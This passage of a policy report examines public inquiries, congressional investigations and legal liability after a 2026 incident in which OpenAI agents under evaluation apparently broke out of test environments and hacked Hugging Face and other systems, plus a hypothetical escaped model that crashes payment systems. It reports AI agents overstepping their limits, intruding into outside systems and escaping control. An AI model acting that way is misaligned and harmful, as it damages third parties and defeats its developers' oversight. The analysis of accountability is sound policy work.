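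| 2008 financial crisis | Congressional leaders | Yes | 20 months | About $10 million | None, because Congress had asked only for the causes |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | President Obama | No | 8 months | Several million dollars | Congress directed most of the civil fines to restoring the Gulf coast but passed few of the safety proposals |
| Grenfell Tower fire in London, 2017 | The prime minister, under the Inquiries Act 2005 | Yes | 7 years | Over £170 million | The government accepted all 58 recommendations of the final report, some only in principle |

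The two inquiries without subpoena power still obtained important evidence. Reagan could order NASA to cooperate, and an engineer from the company that made the boosters told the Challenger commission, in a closed session, that his colleagues had advised against launching in the cold. The oil companies mostly cooperated too. But a developer facing bankruptcy might not cooperate, and even government agencies can hold back documents. The September 11 commission had to subpoena the aviation regulator in 2003.

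The US commission on the 2008 financial crisis published its findings in January 2011, too late to influence the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed the previous July. Its members also disagreed about the causes of the crisis. The six Democratic appointees agreed on one account, three of the four Republican appointees wrote another, and the fourth wrote his own. By contrast, the September 11 commission, with five members from each party, issued a unanimous report.

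Recommendations did best when they were addressed to an agency the president controlled or to an industry that feared another accident, and worst when Congress had to pass a law or reorganise itself. Six famous cases can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is discouraging for AI, where many of the likely recommendations would need new laws. After the September 11 and Deepwater Horizon inquiries, former commissioners set up private projects to track what the government had done, and the Deepwater group gave Congress a D in 2012.

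### The Inquiries Act 2005

Under Britain's Inquiries Act, a minister can set up an inquiry into events that have caused, or could cause, public concern. The minister chooses the chair and, after consulting them, sets the terms of reference, which define what the inquiry will examine.

The inquiry may not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it can state facts from which readers will infer liability. It therefore doesn't have to soften a finding that a company ignored a warning. The Grenfell inquiry found that several manufacturers had deliberately misled the market about the safety of their products, though it could not convict them or order them to pay.

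The chair can require people to testify and hand over documents. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, and the chair can ask the High Court to enforce the demand. These powers also apply to the government. In 2023, the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the Covid inquiry unedited WhatsApp messages from Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, and lost. The powers are much less effective abroad. Some employees of the French company that sold Grenfell's cladding panels refused to testify, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence for foreign proceedings. A British inquiry into the payments failure might also struggle to get testimony from engineers in California.

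Ministers can restrict public access to hearings and the publication of evidence, for example to protect national security. The chair has a similar power. Lord Saville, the judge who led the inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings in Northern Ireland, objected to giving ministers this power when Parliament debated the act, and said he would not serve on an inquiry subject to it. His objection is especially strong when the inquiry is examining ministers. A minister who had hesitated during an AI emergency could later restrict evidence about the delay, and critics would have to persuade a court that the restriction was unlawful.

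A minister can also suspend an inquiry while a prosecution goes ahead, or end it early. The act does not require the government to reply to the recommendations.

### Testimony and prosecution

An inquiry and a criminal investigation often need the same witnesses. Several attorneys general, for example, have expressed interest in looking into the Hugging Face breach, according to Common Dreams. An engineer who expects charges may refuse to answer questions, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects against self-incrimination.

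Congress can overcome a witness's refusal to testify by granting immunity. Two-thirds of a committee's members must approve the request, and a court then orders the witness to testify. The Attorney General can delay the order briefly but can't block it. Prosecutors may still charge the witness but may not use the testimony or anything they learned because of it. If the witness challenges the prosecution, the government has to prove that all its evidence came from sources independent of the testimony.

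Oliver North's case shows how difficult that proof can be. North, a Marine officer on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, helped run a secret operation that sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987, he testified to Congress under immunity, on live television. Prosecutors had sealed much of their evidence in advance and tried to avoid the broadcasts. A jury convicted North of three crimes in 1989.

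An appeals court set the convictions aside the next year. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had been exposed to it, and it might have refreshed or changed their memories. The court wanted the trial judge to check the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. In September 1991, Robert McFarlane, a central witness and North's former superior, said North's testimony had affected his own, and the prosecutor dropped the case.

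The same problem could arise in the payments case. Suppose an engineer testifies under immunity that a manager told her to ignore an alert. If prosecutors later charge her with lying to regulators, the colleagues they call as witnesses will probably have watched that testimony. An inquiry could reduce this risk by letting prosecutors record the colleagues' accounts before she testifies, and by hearing her in private and keeping her testimony sealed until any trial ends. It should also begin with the company's records. In the United States, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so the inquiry could demand the logs without granting anyone immunity.

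Britain made a narrower promise in the Grenfell inquiry. In early 2020, several witnesses from companies involved in refurbishing the tower threatened to stay silent. They testified after the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use a person's spoken evidence against that person, but could still use existing documents. When the inquiry finished, more than seven years after the fire killed 72 people, prosecutors had charged nobody over the fire itself, and families who wanted a trial were still waiting for one.

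### Investigations of the Hugging Face breach

On July 31, 2026, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation of the breach. In August, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath. In their letter, from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, they sought answers about the causes, possible negligence and the regulation needed to prevent a repeat. But The Next Web pointed out that members of the minority party can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

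Casar had little success with OpenAI either. House members asked the company for its internal incident logs by August 24, but it supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). He complained that six days of supervised access for outside investigators was no substitute for releasing the records.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had more authority because he chaired the Senate's disaster management subcommittee. On September 9, he opened an investigation with a letter giving OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) first reported the letter. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had removed important details from its public report.

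Hawley asked for much of what OpenAI had kept outside the METR and Redwood inquiry. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) lists his questions about why the company continued the evaluations after early signs of trouble, why outside investigators had limited access to records and models, and what happened in the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. He also asked for source code, staff communications and the agreements governing the outside team's work.

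Hawley's main accusation is that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let them continue. MeriTalk notes that the outside investigators did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert only partly supports the accusation, because the company says its incident response leaders did not understand what the on-call staff had found. An investigator would need the staff's messages to test that explanation, and OpenAI has a good deal of control over which messages it provides in response to a letter.

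OpenAI's first public response referred to the report it had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face*. The subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before the answers were due. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes how members questioned AI researchers, legal scholars and security experts about future attacks and developers' liability. These witnesses could advise on policy, but only OpenAI's staff could explain the decision of June 27.

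Mother Jones sees the investigation as a mild concession to public anger and doubts that OpenAI will comply. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the late and incomplete logs are some evidence for the magazine's view. The election has since created a more immediate obstacle, because Hawley will lose the chair when Republicans lose control of the Senate in January. A Democratic successor would have to decide whether to continue the investigation.

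In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on October 13. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Hearing the former employees first was useful because the companies then had to respond to specific claims.

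The committee announced its inquiry the next day in UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its chair, Liam Byrne, reported that the companies disagreed about what rules were needed, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. The officials' admission is the more important result so far, since an investigation limited to OpenAI would not have produced it. But Byrne had already concluded that the current approach could not continue, so the companies may doubt that he has an open mind.

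The British inquiry has no end date. The committee plans short reports on particular problems and will check later whether anyone has acted on its recommendations. This approach suits a fast-moving technology better than a seven-year inquiry, but a series of short reports may never give a full account of one incident. The committee also has little power over a witness who refuses to attend. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before another committee, and in 2019 the Commons found him in contempt but only admonished him.

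### The Congress that meets in January 2027

The Democrats' new majorities will give them subpoena power from January 3, when Congress convenes, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The change could be greatest in the House Oversight Committee. Under its current rules, the chair can turn a voluntary request into a subpoena after consulting the senior member of the other party, even if that member disagrees. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the new majority as unlikely to give up that power.

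The Hugging Face breach will compete with Nvidia for committees' attention. Most of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson recorded between November 23 and December 1 concern the chipmaker, its chief executive and exports to China. A committee can investigate both, but the few staff members who understand AI agents may not have time for both.

Several senators want a select committee on AI, a special panel for a subject that no single existing committee covers. Ruben Gallego asked for one on September 9 and Ben Ray Luján on September 24. Luján argued that AI spans the work of committees on security, energy, finance and employment, so a dedicated panel could build expertise that none of them has. The panel would hold hearings, coordinate the Senate's work and recommend policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján's letter did not specify who would sit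 on it or exactly what it would cover.

The dispute over a select committee on AI became part of the Democrats' leadership contest in November. John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Senate leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to support the committee, and Van Hollen did. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted details first, and Bernie Sanders did not commit. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, as saying that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

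WPXI's *The Latest* reports that Van Hollen lost the December 1 vote by 38 to 12. The vote was about the party's leadership, so it did not settle the matter. Three days later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had not decided. House Democrats were considering their own select committee in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which also says that earlier AI panels and working groups had produced little beyond road maps.

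Cruz has an obvious interest in protecting his committee's territory, but he has a point, since a new panel needs weeks to hire staff and agree on rules, and the existing committees would probably keep control of the bills. A select committee makes more sense for investigating an incident, because one staff could work from one set of documents instead of four committees each demanding their own. The resolution creating it would have to include subpoena power and a deadline, and the proposals so far include neither.

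In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues that the government should evaluate systemic failures to establish meaningful regulation. Hawley spoke instead of recklessness. A committee looking for systemic failures could ask whether other developers rely on similar package stores, why nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the run, and which federal agency should have known about it. Congress can't legislate against one bad decision by an on-call team, so these wider questions are more likely to lead to a useful law.

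### Terms of reference for the payments case

Suppose Congress creates a commission soon after the payments failure. Its terms of reference could read as follows:

1. **Scope.** The commission will establish how the model escaped, what the developer, banks and officials knew and did, and what laws or policies should change. It will cover events from the model's first training run until all three countries have restored their payment systems. It will not decide guilt or damages.
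2. **Chair and members.** Congressional leaders of each party will appoint five members. The chair and vice chair will come from different parties. No member may have worked for an AI developer, or for a department under examination, in the past five years.
3. **Technical staff.** At least two members and a third of the investigators will have technical training. The commission may run a preserved copy of the model under guard.
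4. **Testimony.** The chair and vice chair may issue subpoenas together, or six members may do so by vote. Immunity will require seven votes and 30 days' notice to the Justice Department.
5. **Closed evidence.** Hearings will be public unless the chair and vice chair agree to close one to protect intelligence sources, personal data, a pending trial or details that would help someone repeat the attack. The commission will publish a summary of each closed session within 30 days, or after the trial if earlier publication would prejudice it.
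6. **Reports.** An interim report is due after six months and a final report after 12.
7. **Duty to reply.** Each department must accept or reject every recommendation addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons. Congressional committees must vote within six months on each recommendation for a new law.

The inquiry covers a long period because the causes may predate the first visible harm, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. Its subject is narrow so that members don't spend the year debating AI in general. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports, for example, that a Senate bill from March would create a separate commission on AI and jobs. Banks seeking compensation might still use the commission's factual findings in court, which will make some witnesses cautious. That caution is acceptable because this inquiry, unlike a safety board's,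 exists partly to hold people responsible in public.

Congress makes the appointments because the commission has to examine the Commerce Secretary, who works for the president. Equal numbers from each party could produce deadlock, though the September 11 commission managed with the same arrangement. The central question is whether officials acted reasonably at hour 6 on a 20% chance that the threat was real. A chair used to reasoning about probabilities would be better placed to answer it than a judge, whom Britain would probably choose. Carter chose a mathematician, John Kemeny, to chair the Three Mile Island commission. A judge knows how to handle evasive witnesses, but an experienced trial lawyer could lead the questioning instead.

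Technical people should sit on the panel as well as advise it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, put a piece of the booster's rubber seal in iced water at a public hearing and showed that it lost its springiness in the cold. A staff memo could have made the same point, but few people would have read it. Rerunning the model at a hearing could be as persuasive. If a permanent safety board exists, the commission should use the board's technical record and concentrate on the government's decisions.

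The rule on closed evidence is a compromise. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, want Congress to work in the open, as the September 11 commission largely did even on matters of national security. They argue that the nine private AI forums Schumer organised in 2023 contributed to the failure of later bills. Partisan disagreement may explain those failures just as well, but the forums left no full public record, so outsiders couldn't check what the companies had told senators. Some privacy is still useful, since the crucial testimony about Challenger first came out in a closed session. The terms therefore let the commission's leaders, instead of a minister, decide to close a session, but they require a summary and don't list embarrassment to a company or an official as a valid reason.

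An interim report at six months would come about as soon as the full report on Three Mile Island did. It could recommend urgent changes, such as a staffed telephone line, before the investigators had finished examining the model. A Congress lasts two years, so an inquiry that began on its first day and took 20 months would leave four months to pass a law, with an election in the middle. The commission should therefore publish on time even if some classified evidence or foreign testimony is missing, and list what it has not received.

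The duty to reply addresses the weakest part of past inquiries' record, the follow-up to their recommendations. Reagan gave NASA 30 days to explain how it would carry out the Challenger recommendations, and British governments normally answer select committees within two months. The proposed 90 days is longer because several departments would have to agree on a reply. The deadline for Congress is harder to enforce, since either chamber can change its own rules and ignore it. But members would have to do that in public, and victims would learn more from a recorded vote against a recommendation than from a bill that never left committee.

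## Who is legally liable for the losses

A commission on the payments failure could find that the developer ignored a warning, but it could not make the company compensate a shop for a week of lost sales. The shop would have to sue. The Trump administration is counting on the threat of such lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The threat works only if claimants can win, and most claimants in the payments case would probably lose under current American law.

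### Damages, fines and criminal guilt

Civil liability is a duty to compensate people for harm. A regulatory penalty punishes a company for breaking a rule, and the money normally goes to the government. A criminal conviction can also send people to prison, so prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually have to show what the defendant knew or intended. A civil claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

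Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that liability gives a company a direct financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. Fines can also create that incentive, but only damages compensate the shop for its losses.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
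| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a loss that the law recognises | Most of the loss is income, with no injury or property damage |
| Product liability | A product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings, and this caused injury or property damage | Nobody ever sold the model |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity was uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and it caused physical harm | The harm is mostly financial, and courts reserve this rule for activities such as blasting |

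Negligence is the most likely basis for a suit against an AI company, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). American judges often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the loss it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $10 million monitoring system would have lowered the chance of the $30 billion payments failure by a tenth of a percentage point. It would have prevented an expected $30 million of losses, so leaving it out looks careless.

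The harm also has to be foreseeable. Before 2026, a developer could argue that nobody expected agents in a test to break into another company. Minnesota Lawyer notes that this argument gets weaker as such incidents become more common. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

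Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. Conduct often still matters in practice, because many American courts call a design defective only if the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's maker over a teenager's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the claim was based on the app's design, not the ideas it expressed.

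Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock pays for the damage to a neighbour's house even if it took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would apply this rule to developers whose most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

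### The payments case in court

A shop that lost $50,000 of sales because its customers couldn't pay has no contract with the developer, so it can't sue for breach of contract. Negligence law also protects people who have no contract with the developer, but mainly against injury and property damage. Courts usually reject their claims for purely financial loss, because one accident can reduce the income of an almost unlimited number of people.

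Courts can apply this rule firmly, as a case about a gas leak near Los Angeles shows. From October 2015, a storage well leaked for nearly four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled that the company did not owe them compensation for lost income alone.

Suppose repairs to damaged computers made up $3 billion of the losses in the payments case. Victims might be unable to recover the other $27 billion through a negligence claim, however careless the developer had been. Some states allow more claims. New Jersey, for example, lets people recover financial losses if they belong to a specific group that the defendant should have known it was endangering. Banks might qualify, but probably not every shop in the state. Congress could let people claim profits lost in an AI incident even if their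 own property wasn't damaged, as it did for oil spills in 1990.

Claimants would also have to prove causation. In the payments case, officials suspect a faulty update or a criminal on the first day. A bank that failed in hour 5 may also have had an unrelated fault. That bank can recover its whole loss if the evidence makes it 60% likely that the model caused its failure, but nothing if the likelihood is 40%.

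Evidence linking an attack to an AI company can be thin. In May 2026, someone attacked RubyGems, a registry of free software, with hundreds of packages, forcing it to stop accepting new users for a time. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later blamed OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. Without OpenAI's logs, RubyGems would have trouble proving the connection in court. A claimant can demand such records, but usually only after a judge finds the complaint plausible enough to proceed.

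Product liability would not help the shop either, because it applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and the developer never offered this model to anyone. An escaped prototype is more like a chemical that has leaked from a factory. If a court accepted that comparison and treated the model as abnormally dangerous, strict liability would spare the shop from having to prove carelessness. But the usual American rule for such cases covers only physical harm, so the shop would still need a law that compensates lost sales.

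### Hacking laws and human intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, allows suits over financial loss. Anyone who suffers at least $5,000 of loss in a year from a violation can sue, and revenue lost through an interruption of service counts. But the act requires that somebody accessed a computer intentionally, and nobody did in the payments case.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company might still violate the act's provision on reckless damage by switching off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But that provision requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, even if the damage was only reckless, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until July 20. The act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design.

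Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a fact may be treated as knowing it, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm. The doctrine might apply to a developer that turned off its alerts to avoid learning where its agents had gone, but probably not to staff who saw an alert and misjudged it, which is how OpenAI describes the events of June 27. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program carries out the intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

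If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face as part of the job, OpenAI would normally have been liable, even if it had supervised the employee well. This rule doesn't fit software, because American agency law treats a program as its user's instrument, as Dickinson Wright notes. The firm argues that this treatment hurts companies, because they can't disown what their tools do. The treatment also helps companies, because a tool has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to assign responsibility to the people or companies behind the agent. Until courts or legislators adopt such a rule, an agent can do what would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as the law professor Gabriel Weil says in Stanciuc's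 article.

### Dividing the loss among several companies

Several companies may have contributed to an incident. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five kinds of human choice: the goal a system pursues, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises his paper. OpenAI made nearly all of these choices in the Hugging Face case, so there is little to divide. Other cases would involve more parties:

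- **The developer** answers for training, safeguards and, if it runs the model itself, monitoring.
- **A testing contractor** answers for careless work on the test environment, such as the mistaken internet connection behind Anthropic's break-ins.
- **A cloud provider** is not careless merely because it rents out machines, but it may be if it ignores a warning about what is running on them.
- **A deployer**, a business that uses the developer's model for its own purposes, answers for the tasks and permissions it gives an agent. The payments case has no separate deployer.
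- **A victim with weak security** usually loses part of its own compensation. If its weakness also harmed others, they may sue it.

American states have different rules for when one of these parties can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, while joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a court in the payments case accepted all the claims and divided the fault as below. The developer can pay up to $9 billion, the contractor up to $100 million, and the others whatever they owe.

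| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | $9.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Testing contractor | 15% | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Cloud provider | 5% | $1.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Payment companies with weak security | 20% | $6.0 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Unpaid | | $13.4 billion | Nothing |

The last column assumes that the two solvent groups split the shortfall in proportion to their fault. The shops would be paid in full, but the payment companies would pay nearly twice as much as the developer even though they bear a third of the blame. That would encourage the payment companies to improve their security, but it would do less to make the developer careful, because the developer pays $9 billion under either rule.

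Contracts can also shift losses from one party to another. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may decide whether the provider or its customer pays, but it can't take away the rights of a shop that never signed it. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

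### The American bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's two main rules. An operator would be liable under the hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block violations.

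The second rule would largely solve the problem of intent. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. The first rule could be harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what it means for a program to be reckless. Judges would probably have to ask whether the company was reckless in running the program. If the bill keeps the hacking law's definition of loss, a bank could claim for business lost while its systems were down. A shop whose own computers worked throughout would have a weaker case.

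At the Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley spoke of products that "shut down a bank so that folks can't get their money", an example very close to the payments case (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). But he was describing a company that had acted recklessly. If the developer in the payments case had taken reasonable precautions and the model had escaped anyway, the bank would probably get no compensation under Hawley's bill.

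Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act could cover that situation. She released a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. The act is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Under the draft, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. How much the act would help the shops depends on whether the final text covers lost income and models that a company uses only internally.

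Two other proposals build on product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, has separate rules for developers and deployers. A deployer could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the payments case, a deployer would lose that protection when the claims were largest. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, whenever the harm occurred. Victims of the 2026 incidents might therefore be able to use it.

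Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill expressly includes financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would therefore help the shops more than a strict liability rule limited to physical damage, provided a court treats an unreleased model as a product.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act among the measures the next Congress may consider, but says that divided government makes the outcome uncertain. Liability may have a better chance than licensing because senior figures around the president have endorsed it. But these figures argue that existing law is enough, and both proposals are based on the premise that it isn't.

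### The European directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

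These rules would help a patient injured by faulty hospital software much more than they would help anyone in the payments case. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, so a shop couldn't claim for lost sales or a bank for a damaged server. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The developer could use this defence if it ran the model only in America. If it used a European data centre, lawyers could argue that it had put the model into service there.

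Businesses would have to rely on national negligence law, which varies. France, for example, has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A French bank would therefore have to prove causation under ordinary national rules.

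### Lawsuits and enforcement since the breach

Dickinson Wright described two suits against OpenAI in early November, neither from a company that the agents had hacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. It argues that OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the case and points to its published report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model.

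The non-profit may struggle to show that it is the right claimant. California's computer-crime law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and the unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. A dismissal on those grounds would be little guide to whether Hugging Face could win. The computer-crime law also generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

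Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the other suit, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It began before the July breach as a consumer protection case. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state accuses the company of misleading people about the safety of its chatbot, and a court could impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida has since raised the agents' escapes and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an injunction would work more like a licensing requirement than a damages award. It would also let a Florida state judge control research in California, so OpenAI would have strong grounds for an appeal.

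The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. On September 30, Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach can't have been the original reason for it. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as exaggerating the security of test environments. At a panel in October, former commission official Aaron Rieke stressed that such cases concern a company's conduct: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). But the commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general rule, so a settlement with promises about future conduct is more likely than a large payment.

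### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil, who teaches at the University of Houston, set out a more ambitious plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His argument can be broken into five steps:

1. A company that trains or runs a frontier model exposes outsiders to risks, and unless it has to pay for the harm, it will take more risk than is good for society.
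2. Negligence law doesn't make it pay for all of this harm. Claimants must identify a reasonable precaution that the company left out, but some dangers remain even after every known precaution. Courts should therefore apply strict liability.
3. Strict liability doesn't deter the worst outcomes, because the company would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages. In an extreme catastrophe, nobody might be left to sue.
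4. Some smaller incidents have the same causes as a possible catastrophe, and the company can afford to pay for these.
5. When such an incident happens, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger harm the company risked, even if it did not act with malice or recklessness.

Suppose a company can pay at most $9 billion. Running its model creates a 2% chance of an incident that costs $500 million and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $109 billion. It would leave $100 billion of the catastrophe unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. To charge the company for this through the smaller incident, a court would have to award

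$100 million / 0.02 = $5 billion

in punitive damages, on top of the $500 million in compensation.

A $40 million safeguard that halved both risks would prevent an expected $59.5 million of harm, so it would be worth buying. Under strict liability alone, the company would save only $9.5 million in expected damages ($5 million from the smaller incident and $4.5 million from its limited payment for the catastrophe), so it would not buy the safeguard. The prospect of punitive damages would raise the expected saving by $50 million to $59.5 million, giving the company the same incentive as the public.

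The example depends on the safeguard halving both risks. A company might find a cheap way to prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula addresses this by giving more weight to incidents whose prevention would also reduce that risk, but courts would need technical evidence to identify them.

A common objection is that nobody could predict punitive damages. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the damages would fall from $5 billion to $500 million, and no historical data could show which estimate was right. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues more generally that judges and state legislators lack the tools to produce consistent rules. Weil replies that regulators would need to estimate the same risks, and that liability lets companies, which know their systems best, choose their own precautions. This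 is a good answer to anyone who prefers detailed regulation, but it is less convincing about consistency, because a regulator can make one estimate for the whole industry while each jury makes its own. Congress could reduce the inconsistency by having an expert body publish a range of estimates for courts to use.

The Constitution may also limit the awards. In 2003, the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and the award in the example is ten times. The Court has allowed judges to consider harm that could have happened, which supports Weil's argument. But it has also ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and most potential victims of a catastrophe would not be parties.

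The objection that punitive damages would discourage reporting is more serious. OpenAI's strategy chief agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's own email. A developer that expected such an email to cost it $5 billion would be tempted not to send it. Supporters of punitive damages can answer that courts should reduce the award for prompt disclosure and multiply it for concealment. If concealed incidents have a one in four chance of discovery, the standard economic remedy is to multiply the award by four. In the example, that gives $20 billion, more than twice what the company can pay, so the threat would be a much weaker deterrent. Weil's plan would work better alongside a legal duty to report and penalties for executives who ignore it.

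Other critics point out that some harms are too large for any lawsuit. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through smaller incidents, and requiring insurance. That wouldn't help if the catastrophe came first, and it also requires somebody with a loss to sue over. The June near miss at OpenAI's package store was the best opportunity to prevent the breach, but no court could have awarded damages over it, so events of that kind need a regulator.

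### Whether obeying an emergency order should protect a company

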